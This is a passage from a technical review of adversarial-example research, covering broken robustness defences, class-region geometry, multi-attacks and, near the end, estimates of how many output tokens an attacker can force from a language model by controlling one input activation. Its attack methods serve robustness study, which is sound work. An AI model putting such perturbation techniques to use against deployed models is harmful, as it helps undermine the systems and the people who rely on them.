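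Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% with a limit of 0.5. The second figure should have been a warning, because changes of up to 0.5 to each colour value can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier of ten equally common classes can have a robust accuracy above 10% at that limit. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code combined several operations in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary operations, targeted each of the nine wrong classes and repeated the attack from five random starting points, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

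Error-correcting codes are designed for channels that corrupt a limited number of bits. But all M networks in this defence receive the same image, so an attacker can look for one perturbation that changes enough of their outputs to cause a decoding error. A longer code does not prevent this unless the networks have different weaknesses.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) moved further from ordinary labels in *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, training networks to output a large array of numbers for each class, such as the spectrogram of a spoken word. They reported that these networks resisted several attacks better than networks trained on ordinary labels. Such an array leaves far more room to spread the classes apart than K scores do, but it doesn't limit how quickly the output can change as the image changes. The two broken defences didn't limit this either.

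### Distance between outputs and distance between inputs

Spreading the outputs apart does little to guarantee that inputs are far from a decision boundary, because a network can stretch distances. Suppose two class vectors are a distance Δ apart and moving the image by one unit moves the features by at most L units. An image whose features sit exactly on one vector is then at least Δ/(2L) from the boundary with the other class. Multiplying every feature and class vector by ten makes both Δ and L ten times larger but leaves the labels and adversarial examples unchanged.

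The proof by Yang and colleagues requires both a large lead for the correct class and scores that change slowly around the image. The spacing designs controlled the lead but left the scores' rate of change to training. Yang and colleagues estimated that rate for several networks by dividing the total change in the scores by the largest change to any colour value. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio found near each test image averaged 426 for an ordinary network and 13 for the best TRADES network. Slowly changing scores are not enough on their own. A network trained with a penalty on its gradients had a ratio of 29 and a robust accuracy of 21%, while an adversarially trained network had a ratio of 26 and a robust accuracy of 44%.

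Tramèr and colleagues' attack on another of the thirteen defences is a direct example of stretching. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images by at most 8/255, so each image stayed close to the original in input space, but its features, as computed by a standard network, moved close to those of an image from a different class. The attack fooled the classifier every time.

Multi-label classifiers have a much larger output space, but an attacker can sometimes change almost every label in the correct output. These classifiers make a yes-or-no prediction for each label, so with 80 labels, as in the COCO dataset of everyday scenes, they have 2^80 possible outputs, or 80 output bits. In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried to make such classifiers predict yes for every label. A few of their nine attacks succeeded for some networks and datasets,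 and repeated-step attacks did much better than single-step ones. Predicting yes for every label is probably an easier target than an arbitrary set of 40 labels, because the attacker can push all the scores in the same direction.

### Ten classes and a hundred

In their 2019 paper, Pang and colleagues also attacked networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100, and recorded the average L2 size of the smallest perturbations they found.

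| Training | Untargeted, K = 10 | Untargeted, K = 100 | Targeted, K = 10 | Targeted, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07 | 0.047 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Equally spaced vectors | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

For both kinds of training, the nearest wrong label is closer with 100 classes than with ten, and a chosen wrong label is farther away. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. In the classifier with random scores, going from ten to 100 classes should bring the nearest boundary 29% closer and move a typical chosen class 41% farther away. In the ordinarily trained networks, both distances changed by about a third.

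The agreement is partly luck, since the formulas are rough for ten classes and CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class. Having fewer images may well bring the nearest boundary closer, but it doesn't easily explain why a chosen class moved away. The figures for equally spaced vectors are less reliable because Tramèr and colleagues later found much stronger attacks on that design.

### The output layer of a language model

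A language model's last layer also compares a list of features, the final activation, with one vector per class, where each class is a token. The smallest Pythia model has 50,304 tokens (K) and activations of 512 numbers (p). K is about 98 times as large as p, so the vectors can't all be equally spaced and some must be closer together.

The Welch bound limits how well they can avoid one another. Arrange the cosines between all K vectors, including each vector with itself, in a K × K table. As a matrix, this table has at most p non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to K. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least K²/p, and this sum equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting the K entries that compare a vector with itself and averaging over the rest shows that the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, is at least

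√((K − p) / (p(K − 1))).

For 50,304 tokens in 512 dimensions, the bound is 0.044, or an angle of 87.5°. The bound doesn't prove that an arrangement this good exists. But even if the vectors point in random directions, the largest of the 1.3 billion pairwise cosines is only about 0.27, so the closest pair is about 74° apart.

The effect on distances is correspondingly mild. If all vectors have length 1 and the activation equals the vector of one token, the boundary with another token lies halfway between the two vectors. The table gives the distance from the activation to this boundary for the closest pair.

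| Arrangement | K | p | Largest cosine | Distance to nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced | 10 | 9 or more | −0.11 | 0.75 |
| Equally spaced | 1,000 | 999 or more | −0.001 | 0.71 |
| Random directions | 50,304 | 512 | about 0.27 | about 0.60 |
| Evenly around a circle | 7 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Fifty thousand token vectors in 512 dimensions can be spaced farther apart than seven class vectors in two dimensions. Training may still push the vectors of related tokens together, but this is not a necessary result of having so many tokens. These distances are measured in activation space, so the objection about stretching also applies to them.

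When the vectors differ in length, there may also be a token that never has the highest logit, whatever the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and three tokens have the vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). Their logits are 3a, 3b and 0. A fourth token with the vector (1, 1) has the logit a + b, which is the average of the other three. An average can't exceed the largest of its numbers, so the fourth token never has the highest logit. Even when the activation points in the fourth token's own direction, at (1, 1), that token's logit is 2, while the first two tokens have logits of 3.

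In any number of dimensions, a token's class region is empty if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. No input can then make a model output the token if the model always picks the highest logit, though a model that samples tokens could still produce it. If the layer also adds a constant to each logit, that constant counts as one more coordinate of the token's vector. If all vectors have the same length and there are no constants, every token can have the highest logit, because an activation equal to a token's vector gives that token the highest logit.

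Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that a model can never rank first, whatever the input, in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. They found some in 13 models, but these tokens were so rare that they were unlikely to affect quality. In practice, then, having too few dimensions protects hardly any token from a targeted attack.

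### Interference between features

Crowding can do more harm earlier in a network, where the vectors represent features of the input. Gorton and Lewis blame this kind of crowding, called superposition, for much of adversarial vulnerability. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied it in small networks whose features they could control. Each input consists of K groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network must compress the input into p numbers, where p is smaller than K, before computing the scores.

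Suppose four classes share two dimensions and have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the group sums are 5, 4, 0 and 0, the compressed input is (5, 4) and the network correctly outputs the first class. If an attacker then raises the third sum from 0 to 2, the compressed input becomes (3, 4), because the third vector points the opposite way from the first, and the network outputs the second class. The first group still has the largest sum, and the attacker has not changed the evidence for either of the top two classes. With four dimensions, one for each class, raising the third sum would not have affected the scores of the first two.

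The best attack spreads its changes over all the groups. In the example, an L2 perturbation of 0.5 makes the first two scores equal, whereas four separate dimensions would require 0.71. More generally, packing K features evenly into p dimensions makes the best L2 perturbation √(K/p) times as effective. For 50,304 features in 512 dimensions, the factor would be almost ten even if no two features were close together, because an attacker can use many small overlaps at once. A language model's output vectors do not create this weakness by themselves, because they are used only to compute scores from the activation and add nothing to it.

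Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations that a standard attack found with the theoretically optimal ones. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is weak evidence for superposition, since a good attack on any linear network should find the direction that the weights give. Their controlled comparisons are more convincing. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction. In that case 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any size they tried, since every perturbation that changed the output also changed which group had the largest sum. When they added classes without adding dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily.

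The arrangement of the features also affected whether one network's adversarial examples fooled another. With seven classes in two dimensions and unrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 18% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced almost the same arrangement on every network, 94% transferred.

They then moved to CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer just before the scores of a trained image network. The number of classes stayed at ten, while the layer had two, three, five or ten dimensions. Accuracy on unaltered images was 54%, 67%, 76% and 81% respectively. The narrower networks also had lower robust accuracy, even as a share of their accuracy on unaltered images. The number of classes therefore matters relative to the number of dimensions available, at least when there are very few dimensions.

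Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have many more features than classes and still have almost no robust accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues give a cleaner counterexample, a network trained to add two whole numbers and output the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represented its features in perpendicular directions, yet an L2 perturbation of 0.17 changed its answer for 0 + 0. The network receives each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so replacing one number with another takes an L2 change of 1.41. It computes the sum from sine and cosine waves, and the attack works by distorting them.

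## 2022 to 2026: how many class regions surround an image and how many dimensions they fill

Interference between features happens in a network's internal layers. Between 2022 and 2026, several studies returned to the input space and tried to measure entire class regions, including the parts far from any photograph. If each region extends in almost every direction, an image could lie close to all of them, whether there are ten classes or a thousand.

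### Hitting a region with random slices

In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane almost always meet, while two random lines almost always miss each other. In general, two random flat sets almost always meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the space. A line and a plane add up to 1 + 2 = 3, but two lines add up to only 2. The same rule can be used to find the dimension of an unknown flat object. If random planes reliably hit the object in three dimensions and random lines do not, it must be a line.

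In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used this rule to estimate the dimensions of class regions. They took a training image from outside the target class and d random directions, which together define a flat slice of the input space. They then used gradients to search the slice for an input to which the network assigned a high target-class probability. They repeated this ten times for each d and found the value d* at which the search typically reached a probability of 50%. The region's estimated dimension is D − d*.

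In a network trained on CIFAR-10, all ten class regions had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, so random slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to hit them. Class regions in CIFAR-100 networks also reached 3,000 dimensions or more, even though these networks have ten times as many classes.

In the strict sense, each of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if one input gets 95% for "cat", every input in a small enough ball around it gets more than 90%. The slice method measures how large the region looks from the starting image. Suppose that a region is a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance R away. A random slice of d dimensions through the starting image passes the centre at a distance of about R√(1 − d/D), so it hits the ball when d is at least

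D(1 − r²/R²).

If r is half of R, this takes 2,304 dimensions, and the method gives the ball a dimension of only 768. For 72 dimensions to be enough, r must be 98.8% of R, which puts the starting image just outside the ball.

A high dimension therefore implies a short distance if the region is a ball, but not if it is a half-space, because almost any line through the image eventually crosses a flat boundary, however far away the boundary is. The method does not limit how far the search can go within a slice, so finding the region does not prove that it is near the image.

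The linear classifier with random scores shows how distance and the number of classes enter the calculation. Its inputs have length √D. Moving a distance of τ√D within a slice, in the best direction for a chosen class, raises that class's score by about τ√d. The move also changes the other scores at random, and the highest of them becomes about √(1 + τ²) × √(2 ln K). The chosen class therefore wins once d exceeds about

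2 ln K × (1 + 1/τ²).

The table gives the number of slice dimensions that this formula requires.

| K | At any distance | Within the input's own length | Within 10% of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 18 | 930 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 28 | 1,395 |
| 21,000 | 20 | 40 | 2,010 |

For 1,000 classes and ImageNet images, which have 150,528 dimensions, the slice method would give each region about 150,514 dimensions. With 21 times as many classes, each region would lose about six more dimensions. Limiting the distance has a far larger effect than adding classes. In *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, Godfrey (2023) found a predictable trade-off between distance and dimension in experiments that confined the attacker to a subspace of the input space. Fawzi and colleagues had proved such a trade-off for linear classifiers in 2016.

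Fort and colleagues also compared networks and found that the regions' dimension rose with training set size and network width. Networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy under random noise and under 15 common kinds of image corruption. The exception was averaging the outputs of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. None of these tests used adversarial perturbations, for which the later work on confident class regions found the opposite relationship.

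### One perturbation for many images

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, asked how many images a single perturbation can make a classifier mislabel. The attacker chooses a target label for each of n images and looks for one perturbation that, when added to each image, makes the classifier output that image's target label. The search follows the gradient of the average loss over the n images, just as an ordinary attack follows the gradient of the loss for one image.

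The main experiments used an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. With random target labels, 200 steps were enough to find a single perturbation that gave every image its target label in batches of up to about 160. These perturbations were well over the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. Images of random noise were about as easy to attack as photographs. Fort also tried the idea on language models later that year.

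Most multi-attacks would fail on a linear classifier, because a perturbation changes each class's score by the same amount for every image. An attacker could get one image labelled "tree" and another "plane" only if the "tree" score minus the "plane" score were already higher for the first image than for the second. Multi-attacks therefore depend on the network responding differently to the same perturbation on different images.

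Fort estimated N, the number of confident regions around each image, from the largest number of images, n, that a single perturbation could successfully attack. The estimate assumes that a perturbation moves each image into a region whose label is equally likely to be any of the K classes, independently of the other images. All n labels then match the attacker's targets with probability 1/K^n, so an attacker with N regions to try can expect a success only if N is at least K^n. For ten classes and 100 images, this gives 10^100 regions. For 1,000 classes, it gives 10^300 with 100 images and 10^480 with 160. Fort writes the result as 10^O(100), meaning an exponent of the order of 100.

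The independence assumption is doubtful, but more seriously, N counts combinations of labels across many images, not regions around one image. Suppose the label of image A depends only on whether the perturbation brightens the first pixel, and the label of image B only on whether it brightens the second. Each image has two regions around it, yet the attacker can produce all four combinations of labels. With 100 such images, there are 2^100 combinations but still only two regions around each image.

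So multi-attacks can reach an enormous number of label combinations, but this doesn't prove that an enormous number of separate regions surround each photograph. The 2017 search for paths between images with the same label also counts against there being that many regions, because it suggests that each class has one connected region. An ImageNet network would then have about 1,000 regions in total, though each could come close to the same image in many places.

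In other experiments in the paper, Fort found a perturbation that gave one image five different chosen labels when added once, twice and so on up to five times. Fort also found two perturbations whose combinations form a plane through one image. Of 288 grid points on that plane, those labelled "laptop" spell "AGI" and those labelled "turtle" outline a tortoise. These results show that the class regions have intricate shapes, but they don't show how many regions surround an image.

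Fort also attacked 64 noisy copies of one photograph, each with its own target label. This worked as well as attacking 64 different photographs only once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.3. At that noise level, the network gave the original label almost zero probability. Starting points behave independently, as the estimate requires, only when they are far apart.

Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels were easier to fool with multi-attacks than networks trained on real labels. In the slice experiments, shuffled labels lowered the regions' dimension. The two experiments used different networks, but together they suggest that a lower dimension does not by itself make a network harder to attack.

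### Sampling confident class regions

Salvatore and colleagues focus on the link between dimension and robustness. They define a confident class region, which they call a perceptual manifold, as the set of all images in the cube that a network assigns to one class with a probability above a threshold, usually 90%.

To sample a region, the researchers started with an image of random noise, drawing every colour value uniformly between 0 and 1. They changed the image in the direction that most increased the probability of the class, then reset any colour value that had left the allowed range. They repeated these steps until the probability passed the threshold. For CIFAR-10, they collected a million samples per region and used them to estimate the region's dimension in two ways.

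The participation ratio uses the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix:

(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²).

If the samples vary equally in three directions and in no others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than m times the first with probability 1/m^d, so the two distances are usually almost equal when d is large. The second neighbour is at least 10% farther away than the first for 83% of points in two dimensions, but for only 15% in 20 dimensions. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially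 with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat large values as lower bounds.

They applied both estimates to ordinary networks and to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so any text can serve as a class. The confident region for a text contains the images whose similarity score with that text is at least 0.6.

| Network | D | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, region | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, region |
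|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 | 21 to 23 | at least 412 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

For full-size images, CLIP gave the same results for "a photo of a bedroom" as for the nonsense prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The sampled images looked like noise in both cases, so the estimate evidently does not measure how varied bedrooms are.

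In 2022, Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of about 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, much higher than the figure of 10 for photographs. But they also reported that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in a class, which means the ratio cannot exceed about 121, so the figure of 10 is more credible.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with nearly D dimensions fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it. They work this out for a simplified region, a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point c of the cube.

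Let x be a random image. Each coordinate of x and of c has a variance of 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference x − c has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid extends in d directions and has no thickness in the other D − d. The distance in those other directions is unavoidable, and each of them adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance, which gives

(D − d)/6.

For d = 20 and D = 3,072, the squared distance is 508.7, so the distance is 22.6, the same as the average distance between two random images. For d = 3,060, the squared distance is 2 and the distance is 1.4, which is less than the 1.74 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255.

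However, the squared distance has a second term, because x may lie outside the ellipsoid even within the ellipsoid's own d directions, where it is about √(d/6) from the centre. If R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, this term is about (√(d/6) − R)² whenever √(d/6) is larger than R. In the paper's simulation, with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance to a full-dimensional ellipsoid is about 50, so the distance is about 7. This is a third of the distance to a low-dimensional ellipsoid, but four times the size of a typical attack.

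The second term also shows that distance depends on more than dimension. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions has a (D − d)/6 term of zero, but its surface is still about 21.6 from a typical random image, almost as far as a 20-dimensional region would be.

The main evidence from real networks is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. The squared distance from a random starting image to the sampled point was almost zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. These distances are upper bounds, since the search may not find the nearest point. Searches from photographs instead of noise covered slightly shorter distances and ranked the networks similarly. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

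Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, class regions had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. The ratio varied considerably between classes. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the horse, dog and deer regions had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some samples from them looked like those animals. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and no sample was recognisable.

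The resemblance to photographs was limited even in robust networks. Their regions' principal directions matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

### What pure noise would score

All the samples begin as random noise, so if the search barely changes them, their dimension will be that of the noise, whatever the shape of the region. Uniform noise varies equally in all D directions, so its true participation ratio is D. An estimate from N samples is lower, at about D/(1 + D/N). Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, warn that the participation ratio depends on sample size in this way.

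The table compares the reported figures with those expected from a million images of pure noise. The nearest-neighbour values for noise are rough estimates from the spread of distances between random images.

| Measurement | Pure noise | Reported for the region |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, participation ratio | 3,063 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, participation ratio | 130,800 | over 130,000 |
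| CLIP, full-size images, participation ratio | 130,800 | over 135,000 |
| CIFAR-10 network, nearest neighbours | about 470 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, full-size images, nearest neighbours | about 3,500 | at least 3,450 |

The reported figures are close to those for noise in every row. For ordinary networks and CLIP, the estimates seem to describe the starting images rather than the regions. This would also explain why the nonsense prompt scored the same as the real ones.

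The choice of starting images could greatly change the result. If the search began with images of a single colour, which vary in only three ways, and moved them just as little, the participation ratio would be about 3, even though the network and its regions would be the same.

Still, almost any noise image has an input very close to it that an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat". This finding is about distance, and a high participation ratio adds little to it, because samples that have moved only a short distance must have a high ratio.

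The trend across the 18 networks could arise in the same way. If the search adds a random mixture of the same ten patterns to each noise image, the participation ratio depends on how far the images move.

| Squared distance moved | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 |
| 1 | 3,058 |
| 10 | 2,144 |
| 100 | 122 |
| 600 | 20 |

This example contains no information about the shape of the region, yet it produces a strong negative relationship between dimension and distance. Real searches are more complicated, and the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250 rather than 20. To separate the two quantities, researchers would have to sample the same regions from several kinds of starting image, or continue the search inside the region until the samples no longer depended on where they began.

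### Confidence, cause and human perception

Another difficulty with the 90% threshold is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its labels. If two classes have logits that differ by 1, the higher class has a probability of 73%. Tripling the logits raises that to 95%, which puts the input in the confident region. The region grows and extends closer to other images, but the network's robust accuracy stays the same.

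This matters for the comparison because robust networks are less confident. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore outside a robust network's confident "cat" region, and the search has to find an image to which the network assigns a higher cat probability. This may account for some of the extra distance. The CLIP threshold has the same effect, since photographs usually score only about 0.3 against a simple description and the region begins at 0.6.

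Even if dimension and distance were separate measurements, the trend would not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training directly pushes the other classes' regions away from the training images, and a lower dimension could be a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody trained the 18 networks to reduce the dimension of their regions. A direct test would be to train a network for lower dimension, without adversarial examples, and see whether its robust accuracy rises.

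The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues compare a collection of photographs with all the images that a network labels confidently, but people recognise many images that are not ordinary photographs. If we shrank a photograph of a dog to half its width and height, placed it in the middle of a 224 × 224 image and filled the rest with random noise, a person would still see the dog. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and their colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25, images made this way have a ratio of about 500. The set of images that people would call "dog" must be at least this varied. People and networks do differ, since ordinary networks can label pure noise "dog" after a slight change and people would not, but the ratio of 130,000 to 20 is not a good measure of that difference.

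### Many classes can share the space

The measured class regions had nearly the maximum dimension with 1,000 classes as well as with ten. Salvatore and colleagues describe these high-dimensional regions as filling nearly all of the input space, which can't be true of their volume. Class regions never overlap, so on average each one occupies at most a tenth of the input cube for CIFAR-10 and a thousandth for ImageNet.

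A simple classifier shows how this is possible. It takes only ten of an ImageNet picture's 150,528 colour values and tests whether each is above or below 0.5. Each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible results is a class. Every class region is a box with less than a thousandth of the cube's volume. But the box is half as wide as the cube in ten directions and equally wide in the other 150,518, so its participation ratio is about 150,522.

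Every region is also close to every image. To reach a chosen class, an attacker only has to move the colour values that are on the wrong side of 0.5. The root-mean-square L2 distance from a random image to a chosen class is 0.65, while two random images are about 158 apart. Doubling the number of classes requires only one more output bit, and so one more colour value, so the distance would still be less than 0.8 with about 21,000 classes.

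In this example, a thousand regions can each be high-dimensional, tiny in volume and close to every image. Real networks don't divide the cube so neatly, but the example shows why a hundredfold increase in the number of classes need not make any region hard to reach, and why dimension is a poor substitute for volume.

### Measuring the boundary itself

Another approach is to measure the size of the decision boundary. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate it in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, using a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. In two dimensions, the points within a small distance ε of a smooth curve form a strip with an area of about 2ε times the curve's length. In higher dimensions, the volume of the layer around a surface is likewise proportional to the size of the surface when ε is small.

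The volume estimate for the layer within ε of a class boundary uses 100,000 random points drawn around training images. A point counts as inside the layer if the fast gradient sign method can change its label by moving it at most ε. This attack is weak and misses some points, so the estimate is a lower bound. Unlike the nearest-neighbour estimate, it needs no more samples in high dimensions than in low ones.

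Burfitt and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) at different dropout rates. For convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy, while the amount of boundary midway between classes generally rose with dropout. For fully connected networks, the pattern differed between datasets.

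They compared these measurements with ordinary accuracy, not robust accuracy. Still, the share of points within ε of a boundary is close to what an untargeted attack measures, and it doesn't depend on a confidence threshold or on samples that begin as uniform noise. Their values of ε were at most 0.003, less than one brightness step, so the results describe much smaller changes than the usual limit of eight steps. All three datasets have ten classes. Repeating the measurement on the same images with finer labels would show how much boundary the extra classes add near the data and how much the old boundaries move when the network is retrained.

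## 2023: the argument that more outputs than inputs keep adversarial examples away

Almost every image classifier described so far has many more input dimensions than classes. Even an ImageNet-21k classifier has about seven input dimensions for each class. In the 2023 paper that treats each text as a class, Fort proposed that this imbalance is a main cause of adversarial examples.

According to the hypothesis, when there are few classes and many input dimensions, the regions of all the classes border one another, so a small step can take a typical input into any of them. If the output space is larger than the input space, each region could border only some of the others, and a typical input would have no adversarial neighbour except in specially arranged cases.

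### Why a few linear classes all touch

The first half is provable for linear scores. Let class i again have the score s_i = w_i · x + b_i. All K scores are equal at an input x if

(w_i − w_K) · x = b_K − b_i for every i from 1 to K − 1.

These are K − 1 linear equations in D unknowns. They have a solution if K is at most D + 1 and the K − 1 weight differences are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. Random weights almost always meet this independence condition when K is at most D + 1. Let x₀ be a solution.

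Because the weight differences are independent, every pattern of relative changes in the scores corresponds to some direction away from x₀. For any two classes, one such direction keeps their scores equal and lowers all the others relative to them. A point in that direction lies on a boundary between those two classes alone. Every pair of regions therefore touches. With two dimensions and three classes, for example, the regions meet at x₀ like three slices of a pie.

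The proof doesn't limit how far away x₀ is. The linear classifier with random scores has no constants b_i, so all its scores are zero when the input is all zeros, and its regions meet there. An input's distance from that point is its own length, but with 1,000 classes and 150,528 dimensions, a typical input is only about 1% of that length away from a chosen class. The place where all the regions meet therefore doesn't determine how near they are to a typical input.

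### Any number of classes in three dimensions

The second half of the hypothesis would be a theorem if K regions could not all touch one another once K exceeded D + 1. In the plane, at most four connected regions can all border one another, but there is no such limit in three dimensions. Erickson (2018), in *Arbitrarily Large Neighborly Families of Congruent Symmetric Convex 3-Polytopes*, traces this result to Tietze, who proved in 1905 that any number of three-dimensional convex bodies can all touch one another. In Erickson's construction, the bodies are all the same size and shape.

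The following example is from Dewdney and Vranch, and Erickson also describes it. Each class t = 1, 2, …, K has the reference point p_t = (t, t², t³), and every input gets the class of the nearest reference point. This classifier is linear because the nearest point p_t is the one with the highest score p_t · x − |p_t|²/2.

Classes a and b touch if some point c is equally far from their two reference points and farther from all the others. The squared distance from c to p_t is a polynomial in t of degree six. Choosing the three coordinates of c and a radius r fixes the four lowest coefficients of |p_t − c|² − r² at any values we like, and one choice gives

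|p_t − c|² − r² = (t − a)² (t − b)² (t² + 2(a + b)t + 3a² + 3b² + 4ab + 1).

The right-hand side is zero when t is a or b and positive for every other class, so the reference points for a and b are both at distance r from c, and all the others are farther away. Since a and b were arbitrary, every two of the K regions touch, with only three input dimensions and however large K is.

Again, two regions that touch may do so only far from their reference points. With ten classes, the reference points of classes 1 and 10 are about 1,004 apart, but a numerical calculation puts the nearest place where their regions touch about 12,500 from either point. An attacker who starts at the reference point of class 1 and wants class 10 has no reason to go there, because the straight path to the reference point of class 10 is about twelve times shorter, although it passes through other classes.

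### Random classes touch too

The reference points in that example are specially arranged, so the example doesn't refute a claim about generic cases. A theorem about random points is stronger evidence against it. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, studied the convex hull of n points whose d coordinates come from a normal distribution. In low dimensions, most of the points lie inside the hull. In high dimensions, with overwhelming probability, every point is a corner of the hull and every pair of points is joined by an edge, even if n is much larger than d.

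In a classifier whose scores are w_i · x, two weight vectors are the ends of an edge of the hull exactly when, for some input, their two classes tie for the highest score and all other classes score lower. So if every pair of weight vectors forms an edge, every pair of class regions touches.

Donoho and Tanner prove that, in the limit of many dimensions, every group of k + 1 points spans a face of the hull for k up to at least about

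d / (2e ln(n/d)).

For every pair of regions to touch, k only needs to be 1. For 50,304 random token vectors in 512 dimensions, the sizes in the smallest Pythia model, the formula gives a k of about 20. The result is asymptotic, so this figure is only a guide, but it is far above 1. Every pair of token regions would therefore touch, even though there are far more classes than dimensions.

The theorem requires ln n to be small compared with d. So for random classes, it matters how large the logarithm of the number of classes is relative to the number of dimensions. The hypothesis can still be true only if it compares dimensions with output bits rather than classes.

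### Counting classes or counting bits

"A larger output space" can mean more classes or more output bits. In the class-count version, adversarial examples become rare once the number of classes K exceeds D, and a language model that picks a single token is already past that point. In the bit version, they become rare once the output bits exceed the input bits that the attacker controls.

A simple count proves part of the bit version. If a computer stores each of the d numbers in an activation vector with p bits, the vector has at most 2^(dp) possible values. Each value leads to one text if the model always picks the highest logit, so control of one vector can produce at most 2^(dp) different texts. There are V^t texts of t tokens. The chance that a randomly chosen one is reachable is therefore at most

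2^(dp − t log₂ V).

For the smallest Pythia model with 16-bit numbers, dp is 8,192 and log₂ V is 15.6, so the exponent becomes negative at 525 tokens. At 530 tokens, the chance is below one in 10^25.

This count addresses whether any perturbation, however large, can produce a given text. Limiting the perturbation's size reduces the number of available vectors, but may still leave enough for a short text. If a strict limit left only 16 possible values for each number, the vector would still hold 2,048 bits, enough in principle for 131 tokens. Counting alone therefore can't show that a short chosen text has no nearby input that produces it.

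A larger output space also doesn't protect against untargeted attacks. Each text of t + 1 tokens begins with a text of t tokens, so asking for one more token splits the existing classes without moving their boundaries, like dividing "dog" into breeds. The nearest input that produces a different text therefore gets closer or stays at the same distance. A larger output space can only increase the distance to an input that produces a text the attacker chose in advance.

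### The attack multiplier and the attack resistance

To test the bit version, Fort assumed that an attacker needs a constant number of input bits, the attack resistance χ, to set one output bit. The attack multiplier, κ, is the number of output tokens an attacker can set by controlling the activation of one input token.

One activation vector has d numbers of p bits, or dp input bits. Fixing κ tokens means fixing κ log₂ V output bits, and each of these costs χ input bits. Therefore

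χ κ log₂ V = dp.

For Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the measured κ is 24.2. At 15.6 bits per token, that is about 378 output bits fixed by 8,192 input bits, so χ is 8,192/378, or about 21.7. If each input bit could fix one output bit, χ would be 1 and a single vector could fix 524 tokens.

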